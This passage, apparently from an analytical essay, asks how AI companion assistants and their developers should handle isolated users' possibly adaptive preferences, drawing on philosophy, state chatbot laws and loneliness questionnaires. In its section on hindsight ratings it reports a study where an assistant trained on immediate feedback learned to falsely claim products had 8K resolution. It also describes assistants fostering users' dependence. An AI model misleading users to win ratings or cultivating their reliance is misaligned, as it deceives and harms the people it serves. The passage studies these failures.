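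Khader's main example is a teenage girl who accepts the husband her parents have found. There are no decent jobs for girls who finish school, while marriage offers some security. The girl may dream of a career and still judge, correctly, that she would lose too much by refusing. Policymakers who think her problem is low aspirations will try to raise them, which does nothing about the lack of jobs. If they simply prevent the marriage, they may remove her one way out of severe poverty. Khader thinks it may only make sense to take away an option like this if it is replaced with a realistic alternative that the girl recognises as realistic.

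She also lists mistakes that outsiders typically make, according to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. One is to overlook a forced trade-off. A woman who has unprotected sex with a husband who may have HIV might be protecting her income and physical safety, but an outsider might think she doesn't care about her health. Someone reading Mara's chats could make a milder version of this mistake. Perhaps Mara doesn't ring her sister because the sister is worn out from nursing a sick husband, and Mara doesn't want to add to her burdens.

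Khader instead proposes deliberating with the person. An outsider brings only a rough idea of what a decent life includes, and together they work out what a decent life would mean for her and what would have to change. People rarely stop wanting all the things that are good for them. Someone who has given up on friendship may still care about her garden, her health or a niece's exams, and the conversation can start there. Khader admits that her approach has trouble with people who still don't want to flourish after deliberating.

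An assistant could hold a conversation like this more easily than a development agency could, since it is already talking to Mara. It could ask whether she would like more company, believe her answer, and ask again some months later if she mentioned the walking group. But Khader has in mind people who can help change the conditions, and an assistant can't make the book group kinder. A company also trains the assistant, possibly on ratings that favour agreeing with her. If the assistant pressed her instead, it might talk her into an answer. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI which substitutes its own value judgements for a user's risks disempowering her, even when the intentions behind it are good.

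### What a developer can see

A neighbour can notice that Mara has lost weight or isn't answering her phone, but a developer has only what she types. Privacy restrictions limited even Sharma and colleagues to studying single conversations.

The developer also earns money from Mara's use. Shi and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to increase time spent, messages sent and return visits. A company that profits from Reply A therefore has a financial incentive to conclude that Mara's wish for it is authentic, and can describe this as respect for her autonomy. A powerful institution can thus protect its revenue with the paternalism objection, which in Khader's examples protects poor women from such institutions.

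Lawsuits create the opposite incentive. Eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). A company worried about liability may find it safer to cut short any conversation that sounds sad. Neither incentive has much to do with what is good for Mara.

Misjudging where a wish comes from is worse at scale. If the neighbour misjudges Mara, she can tell him so, and he can apologise. When a developer changes how an assistant answers messages like hers, the change affects everyone who sends one, and most of them will never know that the assistant used to answer differently.

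Even a good classifier would be wrong about most of the conversations it flags. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about 1 in 300 conversations. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest (both rates are invented). In 300,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 900 of the 1,000 with severe vulnerability and wrongly flag 5,980 of the other 299,000. Only 900 of its 6,880 flags, or about 13%, would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.3%.

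Severe vulnerability isn't the same as an adaptive preference, either. A man going through a divorce may be extremely vulnerable and want his friends more than ever. If one in five of the correctly flagged people had adapted to a lack of company, fewer than 3% of all flags would pick out such a person.

More conversations would help if the classifier's mistakes were independent, but they probably aren't. If they were, and Mara were either vulnerable in all her conversations or in none, two flags out of two would raise the probability that she was vulnerable from 13% to about 87%. But a woman who likes solitude and writes about it every evening will set off the same false alarm every evening, and a developer who counted flags would become more and more confident that she was vulnerable when she wasn't.

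There are about 6.6 false alarms for every correct flag, so if the company responds the same way to everyone flagged, the response does more good than harm only if it helps a vulnerable person more than about 6.6 times as much as it hurts someone flagged by mistake. Offering to help with a sister's message could easily meet this condition, because the offer does so little harm to people flagged by mistake. Ending the conversation probably wouldn't, except perhaps when someone's life was in danger.

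### When companies take something away

In February 2023, an update to Replika restricted erotic role-play, which many users had made part of their relationships with their AI companions. UnHerd reports that these users revolted and complained that their companions had been lobotomised. The next month, the company restored the feature for people who had joined before the change.

OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-4o, a model that some ChatGPT users loved for its warmth. OpenAI removed the model when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but after protests it brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days. In February 2026 it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, this time with about two weeks' notice.

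The protests show that people lost something they wanted badly, but not whether it was good for them or whether the wish was adaptive or induced. The loss matters no less if the wish was induced. If a company's product created the wish, the company bears more responsibility for what happens when it takes the product away.

Khader's condition about replacing what one removes applies well to Replika. A user whose companion suddenly turned cold had no realistic substitute, since another app would not have been the same companion. Advance notice helps a little, because it gives people time to say goodbye or find someone else to talk to. Replika's eventual solution of keeping the feature for existing users also makes sense if the aim is to avoid encouraging new attachments without breaking old ones, whatever the company's reasons were.

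### Overriding, declining and widening

A developer who suspects that a wish comes from deprivation can respond in several different ways, and the paternalism objection applies more strongly to some than to others.

The developer can have the assistant override the request, so that when Mara asks it to stay and talk, it refuses or sends her to a helpline. This needs the most justification, and showing that her wish is adaptive isn't enough, because the assistant may still be the best company she can get tonight, like the marriage in Khader's example. The developer would need good evidence of serious harm to her in particular, and a flag that is right 13% of the time falls far short of that. It would also need some reason to think that refusing would leave her better off, and it should tell her what it is doing and why.

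The developer can avoid deepening Mara's dependence by having the assistant stay and talk but not invite her back, say that it missed her, or hint that it will be hurt if she leaves. She hasn't asked for any of this, so leaving it out doesn't deny her a request. The developer doesn't need to know which of the four Maras is using the assistant, because it can apply the same policy to everyone and justify it by the general effects of such behaviour. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people did no better emotionally with warm versions than with cool ones. But this justification only covers behaviour that users haven't asked for. If Mara says, "Please ask me to come back tomorrow, it helps me get through the day," then leaving out the invitation overrides her, and the developer owes her a better reason.

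Or it can widen her options. Reply B does this by helping with her sister's message, and telling the man at home about a telephone befriending service does the same for him. This needs the least justification, since they can both say no and an offer made to the wrong person usually does little harm. Repeated offers can do some, because a woman who has always liked solitude will eventually hear another mention of her sister as an opinion about how she lives. The developer should make sure the options are real, and the assistant should drop the subject once she declines, unless she raises it again or something in her life changes.

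The developer also needs a justification for leaving the assistant as it is. If training on ratings has already made the assistant more inclined to invite people back, the developer has influenced Mara's wishes, and changing nothing would be a choice to keep influencing them.

### What companion-chatbot laws require

American states have mostly avoided judging adults' wishes. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. It excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service, and some video-game characters and voice assistants.

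For adult users, the law has two main requirements. The operator must say clearly that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. The operator must also have a published protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. For users it knows to be minors, the operator must also disclose that they are talking to AI, remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

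By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws of this kind, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect, and the other nine were due to follow in 2027. They share a focus on disclosure, minors, crises and stopping chatbots from posing as licensed professionals, but the details differ. For example, some states require regular reminders only for minors, while others also require them for adults (MultiState, *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

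Legislators are much more willing to overrule children. Washington's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, restricts "manipulative engagement techniques" for minors. These include building romantic bonds and asking for purchases presented as necessary to maintain the relationship (IAPP, *A view from DC*). In September 2026 California passed further laws to protect children, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Developers must also assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit.

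New York went furthest in October 2026, when it banned a dozen "unsafe" companion features for under-18s, also from 1 January 2027. One of them is pretending to be a friend (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*). The state attorney general can sue developers who break the law, and the penalties can include shutting down the chatbot. Companies will have to check users' ages and offer at least one way to do so that doesn't rely on government identification (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

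The difference in treatment is easy to defend. People generally accept more paternalism towards children, and a rule based on age doesn't require anyone to decide whose wishes come from deprivation. But the difference means California's 2025 law does little for Mara, because it doesn't stop an assistant from inviting an adult back every evening, provided she knows it is an AI.

Shi and colleagues criticise the same law for focusing on isolated interactions when the risk builds up over months, and they want it to clearly cover general assistants. They propose that companies warn new users that their preferences may shift away from people, and tell them when a conversation has turned from a task to emotional support. They would also limit how much an assistant remembers between emotional conversations, and stop companies from tying emotional support to measures such as time spent and return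 visits.

These proposals interfere with users to very different degrees. A cap on memory would override the wishes of people who want an assistant to remember their husband's name, many of whom would have good reason to object. A notice that the conversation has become emotional might embarrass someone just beginning to open up. Ending the link with return visits restricts only the company. Mara could still come back whenever she liked, and nobody would have to judge why she wanted to.

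## Counting only informed, delayed or endorsed preferences

A company that stops rewarding return visits still has to train its assistant on something. It could keep treating what users prefer as what is good for them, but ignore preferences that look unreliable, such as those a user formed without knowing the facts or would take back a week later. Mara would still decide what is good for herself, which should appeal to anyone who worries about paternalism. The developer would only have to decide which of her preferences to count.

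### What Mara would want if she knew more

The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1970s that welfare depends on a person's "true" preferences, meaning those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing. These may differ from the preferences she shows in her choices. The philosopher Peter Railton refined the idea in the 1980s by asking what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual self to want. In his example, a traveller who feels ill craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated or that milk will be hard to digest. A fully informed version of him would want him to drink clear fluids instead.

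Railton's refinement matters because people who know more may need different things. A Mara who knew that her sister would write back warmly might need no help with the message. She could still want the actual Mara, who doesn't know this, to get help.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, considers whether AI should follow informed preferences. He criticises the alternative of following revealed preferences, the ones people show by what they do, partly because deprived people may have learned to want too little. Following informed preferences would avoid many errors caused by missing information or poor reasoning. But nobody can observe these preferences directly, so someone has to apply a corrective filter to the ones people show. Gabriel adds, following Hume, that a person can be fully informed and reason well about means while pursuing any end, including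 one that harms her. This applies to adaptive preferences too. If Mara has stopped wanting friends, knowing everything about her neighbours might not make her want friends again.

The filter also requires a theory of which choices are mistakes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and errors, even the absurd one in which people try to frustrate their own preferences. Mara might pick Reply A because she enjoys her evenings with the assistant, or she might want to write to her sister but wrongly believe that her sister is angry with her.

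The simplest way to find out what an informed user would choose is to give her the facts and ask again. For instance, before raters compare replies, a company could tell them that two weeks of texting a chatbot reduced students' loneliness no more than a one-sentence journal did. It could then train a reward model on their choices. Few users would sit through such a briefing, so the company would probably rely on paid raters or have an AI model predict an informed user's choices.

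The briefing would help the friendless Mara if she has overlooked something, such as a lunch club she wrongly thinks is only for churchgoers. It might also make the Mara who drifted away from her walking group think again, since she may not know that a month of confiding in ChatGPT made people less likely to choose a human for such conversations. The Mara who has always liked solitude would sensibly ignore it. It wouldn't help the Mara who gave up on people, unless she gave up because she was mistaken about them.

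Superson raises this problem in "Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests" (2005). She argues that a woman can be fully informed and mentally well and still have slavish desires, so the usual tests don't exclude them. She therefore also requires that someone who appreciated her own equal worth could rationally adopt the desire. This would rule out a widow's preference for staying at home if it comes from having absorbed the idea that nobody wants to hear from widows. It would probably allow the preference of the Mara whom the book group excluded, who may want nothing more to do with people because she knows she deserved better.

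### Ratings given later

Another way to inform people is to wait until they have seen what happens. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that RLHF can go wrong because raters have to guess how an assistant's advice will turn out, and the assistant can influence the guess. In simplified form, they compare two ways of valuing a conversation:

- at the time: the average of U(s; θ) over the states s that the person expects;
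- in hindsight: the average of U(s; θ) over the states s that a separate model of the world predicts.

Here s is the state of the world after the conversation, θ is the person's preferences, and U is how well things will go for her by those preferences. An assistant can raise the first value by making her too optimistic. It can't raise the second that way, because the separate model makes its predictions without access to what the assistant told her. Even if the predictions are inaccurate, the assistant gains nothing by distorting them.

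Liang and colleagues tested this with a shopping assistant that knew the price and features of three products. An AI model played a customer who had to ask the assistant for this information. The simulation then predicted what happened after the customer's decision, and the evaluator saw that outcome before giving feedback. Training the assistant on this hindsight feedback raised both satisfaction and true utility. When the researchers trained it on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose but true utility fell below zero. The assistant learned, for example, to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none of them did.

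They then had 200 people shop with one of two trained assistants. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirements. True utility was −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest available price.

| | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained on hindsight |
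|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first rating would have seen almost no difference between a misleading assistant and a useful one. The effect also spread slightly beyond shopping. On one measure of sycophancy, where lower is better, the untrained model scored 0.685. Training on immediate feedback raised the score to 0.700, and training on hindsight lowered it to 0.667.

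These results are strong evidence that hindsight corrects false expectations, but much weaker evidence about adaptation, because the user's preferences, θ, are the same in both formulas. The researchers also told participants what to want, such as an 8K television, so nobody could come to prefer a worse one. If Reply A harms Mara, it may do so by changing her preferences while leaving her beliefs accurate.

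Another limitation of the study is that participants who bought nothing received no further information, so their second rating couldn't reflect what they had missed. Mara will be in the same position if she never answers her sister, because she won't find out how her sister would have replied.

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, collected later ratings in everyday use. Their browser extension, BITE, asked people to rate conversations with an AI assistant on six qualities, such as accuracy and trustworthiness. It then looked for a related event in their browsing or email, such as a hotel confirmation after a chat about travel, and asked whether they would change their ratings. Over two weeks, eight people had 182 conversations on the topics the extension covered, which included relationships, and gave follow-up ratings for 71 of them.

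Most changes in trust were downward, and participants attributed them to checking facts or reconsidering their options. This is weak evidence, since the study had only eight participants and a p-value of 0.045. If the researchers tested all six qualities and these varied independently, at least one result this strong would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The extension only collects ratings, and nobody has trained an assistant on them.

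A system like this could become biased towards A. If Mara sends the message that B helped her write, her sister's reply could prompt a follow-up question, but if she accepts A's invitation, she only has another chat with the assistant, which wouldn't prompt one. The company would learn when B turned out badly, for example because her sister replied coldly, but never what Mara had lost by accepting A's invitation. It could avoid this by asking about every conversation after a fixed time, whether or not anything seemed to have happened.

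Someone still has to choose how long to wait, and a longer wait reveals more of a reply's consequences but gives the user more time to adapt to them. After a week, Mara would know whether her sister had written back, and she would want much the same things as before. After six months, she would know whether she was still in touch with anyone, but she might no longer mind if she wasn't. It would be sensible to ask about the results of a reply within a few weeks and to treat contentment half a year later with more caution. Even so, in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, much of the appeal of a warm manner had already faded within four weeks.

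Late ratings would help most when Mara still has something to regret. If she is friendless in January and has good friends by June, she may wish the assistant had encouraged her sooner. If she drifted away from the walking group and misses it, she can report that too. But her June rating will probably favour A if she has decided that the walkers were dull, if she gave up on people before she opened the app, or if she has always liked solitude.

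Simulation has an advantage over waiting because raters could read about six months with A and six months with B before living through either, and judge both by the preferences they have now. But the simulator would have to predict how two sisters get on over half a year, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that simple simulations may not capture complicated processes over long periods. A simulator trained too heavily on novels in which estranged sisters make up would be biased towards B.

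### Reliance that a person would endorse

Some people have no regrets about relying on an assistant because they have never thought about it. A developer could therefore ask whether they would approve of that reliance if they did think about it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, includes a test of this kind. It says that acceptable forms of reliance are those "a person would endorse on reflection". For instance, a user who asks for computer code may not want to learn to write it herself.

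They make an exception for people who have said they want to improve their own abilities, and for cases where Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in the person's interest. One of their examples is emotional support, which Claude can provide while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. This is close to Reply B and very different from sending Mara to a helpline because she sounds lonely.

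Anthropic uses the document in training, though Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. Developers can turn a written test into a training signal by having an AI model judge which of two replies a user would endorse on reflection, then training a reward model on those judgements. This wouldn't require asking Mara, but from one late-night message the AI judge could do little better than guess what most people would endorse. Most people want to stay in touch with their sisters, so it would probably pick B. That is a reasonable guess if Mara is the friendless version, but a poor one if she has always liked solitude.

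The company could instead ask Mara once a month whether she is happy with how much she relies on the assistant. But her answer would cover perhaps 300 replies, so the company would learn little about which ones had helped or harmed her. The question would be more useful for comparing versions of the assistant. A company could randomly give users one of two versions for several months, ask both groups the question, and train towards the version that more people endorsed. It would also have to count the people who left, since someone who stopped using the assistant because she had come to rely on it too much would otherwise be missing from the results.

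Besides endorsement, Askell and colleagues want Claude to draw on what people have generally learned about being a good presence in someone's life. They say people often see fostering isolation as corrosive, encouraging genuine connection as a sign of real care, and moralising as disrespectful. This gives Claude a reason to favour B even if Mara would endorse A. The developer is then no longer just filtering her preferences, because the value of connection doesn't depend on whether she wants it.

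They leave much of this to Claude's judgement, partly because they worry about what a model might learn from a rigid rule. A model trained always to recommend professional help when emotions come up might learn to protect itself rather than help the person it is talking to.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how ChatGPT should behave, forbids the assistant from engaging in a relationship that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". Neither users nor companies that build on OpenAI's models can turn this rule off, although OpenAI prefers to make its instructions easy to override in order to avoid paternalism.

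The rule doesn't depend on endorsement. If talking to the assistant every night made Mara lose interest in her walking group, the assistant broke the rule even if she is glad of the change. The rule therefore suits induced preferences better than any test of what she now thinks. What it requires is less clear if Mara gave up on people before she began using the assistant, since the assistant can't undermine a desire she no longer had. Perhaps it could still weaken her capacity for company by leaving her out of practice.

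OpenAI also gives sample conversations. When a user is thinking of giving up on friends who never understand, the approved reply sympathises, suggests telling them so, and mentions talking to someone else the user trusts. The rejected reply agrees that people let you down and suggests focusing on the bond with the assistant. When a user feels a little lonely one evening, the approved reply offers to talk, while the rejected one tells the user how happy these talks make the assistant. Reply A falls between the approved and rejected replies. It doesn't criticise Mara's sister or claim to have feelings, but it encourages Mara to come back when she hasn't asked for that.

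A rule like this can enter training through example conversations or through an AI judge that checks replies against it. It can also serve as a test before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* says that the company's standard safety testing for new models now includes emotional reliance. For teenagers, OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* adds a commitment to encourage offline relationships, not only to avoid undermining them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that the company clarified its guidance on relationships with teenagers again in August 2026.

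### Values in place of momentary preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that preferences are the right thing to filter. In their view, people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and may have no settled preference when two values conflict. Mara might value both a peaceful evening and being a good sister without having decided how to weigh them. When a company makes her choose between A and B, it records a preference she may have formed on the spot.

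They also argue that preferences change too much over time and between situations to guide a general-purpose assistant. Instead, they say, it should meet standards for a good assistant that the people it affects negotiate and agree on. Those standards might include helping people keep up their friendships. Mara could then get help with her sister's message even if she had never asked for it. But other people would largely have set the standards she lived with, and isolated people may be the least likely to take part in the negotiations.

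*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), by Joe Edelman and colleagues, proposes that AI systems use "thick" models of value, which have enough structure to distinguish a person's enduring values from fleeting preferences. It also argues that the institutions around an AI system have to be aligned with what people value. An assistant that accurately modeled how much Mara valued her sister would do Mara little good if the company running it earned more whenever she stayed online.

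An assistant could collect values by asking Mara what matters to her about how she spends her evenings and letting her correct its summary. An AI judge could then score replies by how well they served the values she described. The friendless Mara would probably mention friends, and so might the Mara who drifted away from the walking group, if she hasn't yet talked herself out of wanting them. The solitary Mara would mention peace and her books.

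Asking about values works better than asking about wants for some people who have given up. Sen's resigned people still value what they lack, although they no longer let themselves want it. If Mara is like them, she might say that she wants nobody but that friendship is one of the best things in life. A developer who asked only about her wants would miss that she values friendship. Asking about values wouldn't help if she were more like Elster's fox, who now thinks badly of the grapes. She would sincerely say that friends are overrated, and the assistant would take this to be one of her enduring values.

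### Wishes that pass every filter

The Mara who gave up on people could pass all of these tests. She knows that the neighbour is friendly and that she might enjoy the walking group. By June she has no regrets, and she approves of her reliance on the assistant when she thinks about it. She says she values peace when asked about her values.

Each filter compares her wish with something else in her mind, such as her beliefs, her later feelings or her considered judgement. This works when the wish conflicts with them. But years of rebuffs can change her feelings and judgements along with the wish, leaving no conflict to detect.

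| Filter | A wish it would correct | A wish it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | She avoids her sister because she wrongly thinks her sister is angry | She knows her sister would love to hear from her, and doesn't want to write |
| Delayed | She picks A tonight, and by Friday she wishes she had answered the message | By June she no longer minds that her sister has stopped writing |
| Endorsed | She keeps opening the app and wishes she could stop | She is glad that she no longer needs people |
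| Values | She says friendship matters most, but hasn't called anyone for a month | She says friends were never worth the trouble |

Filtering out impulsive and misinformed choices could still help a lot. In the earlier example with invented numbers, isolated users chose A 85% of the time, averaged over four equal groups. Suppose a filter lowers the rate of choosing A from 90% to 40% among those who would gladly see friends, from 80% to 60% among those who drifted away from theirs, and from 95% to 90% among those who gave up on people. Those who have always liked solitude stay at 75%. The average falls to about 66%. If isolated users again give a fifth of the ratings and everyone else chooses A 45% of the time, the trained assistant will give A about 43% of the time, down from 77%.

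However, that improvement comes from pooling everyone's ratings. If the reward model can recognise isolated users and learns a separate gap for them, they will get B only about once in 850 replies, including the friendless group, who now choose B 60% of the time. A better filter therefore doesn't remove the need to tell isolated people apart or to optimise less hard.

A preference theorist may see nothing wrong with the preferences that pass these filters. On this view, if Mara is informed, content and thoughtful, her wish is as much her own as anybody's, and she deserves the same respect as the woman who has always liked solitude. Bruckner would probably agree. But the filters don't detect one difference between the two women. Mara, who gave up on people, might want friends again if people were kind to her for a while, and she may never discover this by thinking about it alone.

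### Trying the missing option

A defender of the endorsement test can reply that reflection should include experience. John Stuart Mill held that the best judges of two pleasures are people who know both. By that standard, Mara's approval of her evenings would count fully only if she had also had some good company recently. This requirement fits Khader's definition, which depends on whether a person might change her preference in better conditions. It would also distinguish the Mara who gave up on people from the solitary one, provided that only the first changed her mind.

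Even brief experience can change what people want. Shi and colleagues found that five minutes with a stranger made people less likely to ask for an AI next time. Mara might need much longer because, unlike those people, she has spent years being rebuffed.

Some of this experience would be cheap to supply. The four-week telephone programme that De Freitas and colleagues cite involves about 80 to 200 minutes of calls per person. If callers earned $20 an hour, their time would cost about $27 to $67 per person. A company could give 1,000 isolated raters this experience for at most $67,000, plus the cost of recruiting and training the callers. It could then ask the raters to compare replies like A and B. For ten million users, the callers' time alone would cost about $270 million to $670 million.

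But a paid caller isn't quite what Mara has been missing. The book group convinced her that people don't want her around, and someone who calls because it's his job can't do much to disprove that. A company can pay for introductions, but it can't buy a friendship, which takes months and needs another person who wants it too.

The experience could also leave people worse off. Another rebuff could confirm what Mara believes about people, and the man whose illness keeps him at home might be lonelier after four weeks of calls than if nobody had called. Liang and colleagues simulated outcomes partly because exposing people to real ones is materially and ethically difficult. A simulation would be a poor substitute here, since Mara could read about a pleasant supper and still not know whether she would enjoy it.

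The people whose answers matter most are also the least likely to take part. If a company invited 250 people from each of the four groups, and 60% of the friendless accepted but only 10% of those who gave up on people, it would get answers from 150 of the friendless and 25 of those who gave up. It could count each of the 25 six times to make up the difference, but those who agree to try spending time with people again have probably given up on them less completely than the 225 who refused.

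Mill's standard also applies to sociable people. A man with a busy social life may be sure that Mara is missing something, but if he has never spent a quiet month alone, he isn't a competent judge either. On Terlazzo's argument, several months of company might change Mara's wishes rather than reveal them.

Ratings from such a panel would be better evidence about isolated people than any late-night click, but they still wouldn't be Mara's own. If 70% of those who had tried company came to prefer B, a developer would have a good reason to make B the default. But if Mara kept turning B down, the developer would have no reason to think she was in the 70%.

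Reply B could also supply a little of the missing experience. It helps Mara send one message, and from her sister's answer she can learn something about her sister that no briefing could teach her. If the answer is kind, she may want to write again. This requires almost nothing, but it does less for the man at home, who has no message to answer and would need someone to ring him first. If Mara spends several months among people who treat her well and still prefers her evenings with the assistant, a developer who goes by preferences has no reason left to discount that preference.

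## Measuring capabilities, needs and social contact

Instead of asking what Mara prefers, a developer could measure how lonely she feels, how many people she hears from, or whether she could have company if she wanted it. One of these measures would then replace approval as the welfare target, the quantity that training or evaluation treats as the user's good. Researchers have measured such things for years, usually with questionnaires that take a few minutes. But they designed the questionnaires to study people, and had no reason to expect that anyone would train an AI assistant to improve the answers.

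### What the questionnaires contain

Psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles developed the UCLA Loneliness Scale in the 1970s. Its current version has 20 questions. *Hikikomori in the Middle East* gives two examples, which ask how often someone feels she lacks companionship and how often she feels close to others. People answer from 1 (never) to 4 (always). Nine questions, including the one about feeling close, are worded positively, so researchers reverse their scores before adding up all 20. The total runs from 20 to 80, and a higher total means more loneliness, according to *Beyond contextual stressors*, a study of prison officers.

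Large surveys rarely have room for 20 questions. In *Measuring loneliness* (2018), the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) recommends a shorter scale of three questions about how often people lack companionship, feel left out, and feel isolated from others. Analysts following Government Statistical Service guidance (GSS, 2020) score each answer from 1 to 3 and add the scores, giving a total from 3 to 9. None of the questions contains the word "lonely", because some people, perhaps especially older men, don't like to admit to being lonely. ONS recommends then asking people directly how often they feel lonely, so that they can also judge for themselves.

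Researchers often use the short form of the Lubben Social Network Scale to measure how many people someone can turn to. *Differences in Loneliness and Social Isolation among Community-Dwelling Older Adults* sets out the scale in full. People report how many relatives they see or hear from at least once a month, how many they feel close enough to call on for help, and how many they could talk to about private matters. They then answer the same questions about friends. An answer of none scores 0, one person scores 1, two score 2, three or four score 3, five to eight score 4, and nine or more score 5. The total runs from 0 to 30. A total below 12 counts as a sign of isolation and means the person has, on average, fewer than two people for each purpose, according to *Social factors and the prevalence of social isolation*.

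Other questionnaires measure psychological needs. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan argue that everyone needs autonomy (acting by one's own choice), competence (being able to do things well) and relatedness (close ties with people who care about each other). The Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale has 24 statements about these needs, such as "I feel that the people I care about also care about me." People rate each one from 1 (not true at all) to 5 (completely true).

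Deci and Ryan hold that people suffer when these needs go unmet, even if they don't want what they are missing. Beiwen Chen and colleagues tested this in 2015 with about 1,000 young people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. People whose needs were better satisfied reported higher wellbeing, and the link was about as strong among those with little desire to satisfy them. This is some evidence against the view that friendship benefits only those who want it. But the finding is a correlation between people's own answers, and probably few of them had spent years without friends.

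Health economists developed another questionnaire, ICECAP-A, to measure capability. It has one question on each of five attributes: stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. For attachment, people choose one of four levels, the highest of which is "I can have a lot of love, friendship and support." The attributes came from 36 interviews with members of the British public about what mattered in their lives, according to *A longitudinal assessment of the responsiveness of the ICECAP-A*.

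Researchers can turn the five answers into a single score using weights from the UK general population, as *Capability wellbeing of parents caring for children with rare diseases* describes. The weights come from best–worst scaling, in which people read a description of somebody's life and pick the best and worst thing about it. In the resulting score, more enjoyment can make up for less friendship, so a developer worried about isolation should look at the attachment answer by itself.

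### Feeling less lonely without more company

Perlman and Peplau (1984), whose definition of loneliness many researchers use, point out that people sometimes become lonely because their needs change while their contacts stay the same. A loneliness score may likewise fall because someone has come to want less.

Some people lower their expectations on purpose. In *The Longitudinal Aging Study Amsterdam*, people aged 62 to 100 who were asked how to cope with loneliness suggested lowering one's expectations as well as improving one's relationships. *Resilience applications to social isolation and loneliness in older adults* notes that some older people coped with the isolation of the pandemic partly by expecting less contact.

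Lowering expectations isn't always harmful. A woman who expects her daughter to phone every day may be happier if she comes to expect a call only on Sundays, and her daughter may find it easier to call. *Understanding and Addressing Older Adults’ Loneliness* describes a programme that helped older women clarify what they expected of their friendships and reduced their loneliness. But a lower loneliness score doesn't show whether a woman has found more company, dropped an unreasonable expectation, or given up.

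Suppose that in January Mara answers "often" to all three short questions, and that her sister is the only person she hears from, could call on, or could confide in. Here are three ways she might answer in June:

| | Three-item loneliness (3 to 9) | Lubben network (0 to 30) |
|---|---|---|
| January | 9 | 3 |
| June, after she has made some friends | 4 | 9 |
| June, after she has given up on making friends | 4 | 3 |
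| June, after she has also lost touch with her sister and stopped minding | 4 | 0 |

Her loneliness score falls by 5 points in all three cases. A developer who looked only at that score would rate an assistant that talked her out of wanting friends as highly as one that helped her find some. The Lubben score differs across the three cases, so a developer needs both scores.

The count isn't enough by itself, either. In the best of the three outcomes, Mara hears from three friends, could call on two of them and confides in one. She still scores below 12 and so counts as isolated, though three friends and a sister may be plenty for her. A man with nine relatives could score higher even if they all make him miserable.

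Both kinds of measure may also miss real improvements. The UK government's *Research on the measurement of loneliness* (2025) reviewed 50 studies that tracked loneliness during a programme or activity, and found no evidence on which scale best captures changes over time. People who run these programmes also worry that the short scale isn't sensitive enough. For example, a befriending scheme might give someone a companion but leave him feeling just as left out, so only one of his three answers would improve.

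Even that one answer is ambiguous when the user has an assistant. If Mara talks to it every evening, she might truthfully answer that she hardly ever lacks companionship. A company that wants to know about human companionship would have to say so in the question.

### Same contacts, different opportunities

Loneliness scores and contact counts together can't distinguish a Mara who has always liked solitude from one who gave up on people after years of rebuffs. Neither feels lonely, and each hears only from her sister. They differ in the company available to them, since the first could have supper with her neighbour tomorrow and the second has nobody who would invite her.

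A functioning is easier to measure than a capability because it has already happened. Mara can count how many times she spoke to her sister last month. To report a capability, she has to judge what would happen if she tried to do something, and a contented recluse may not have tried for years. The answer also depends on other people. Mara can't tell whether the walking group would welcome her without going, and past rebuffs may have made her either too pessimistic or realistic about it.

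Al-Janabi, Keeley and colleagues (2013), in *Can capabilities be self-reported?*, asked 34 people in Britain to think aloud as they filled in ICECAP-A. The researchers found mistakes or difficulties in 16 of 170 answers, not far from the rate for an ordinary health questionnaire. The attachment question was among the harder ones, with problems in 5 of 34 answers.

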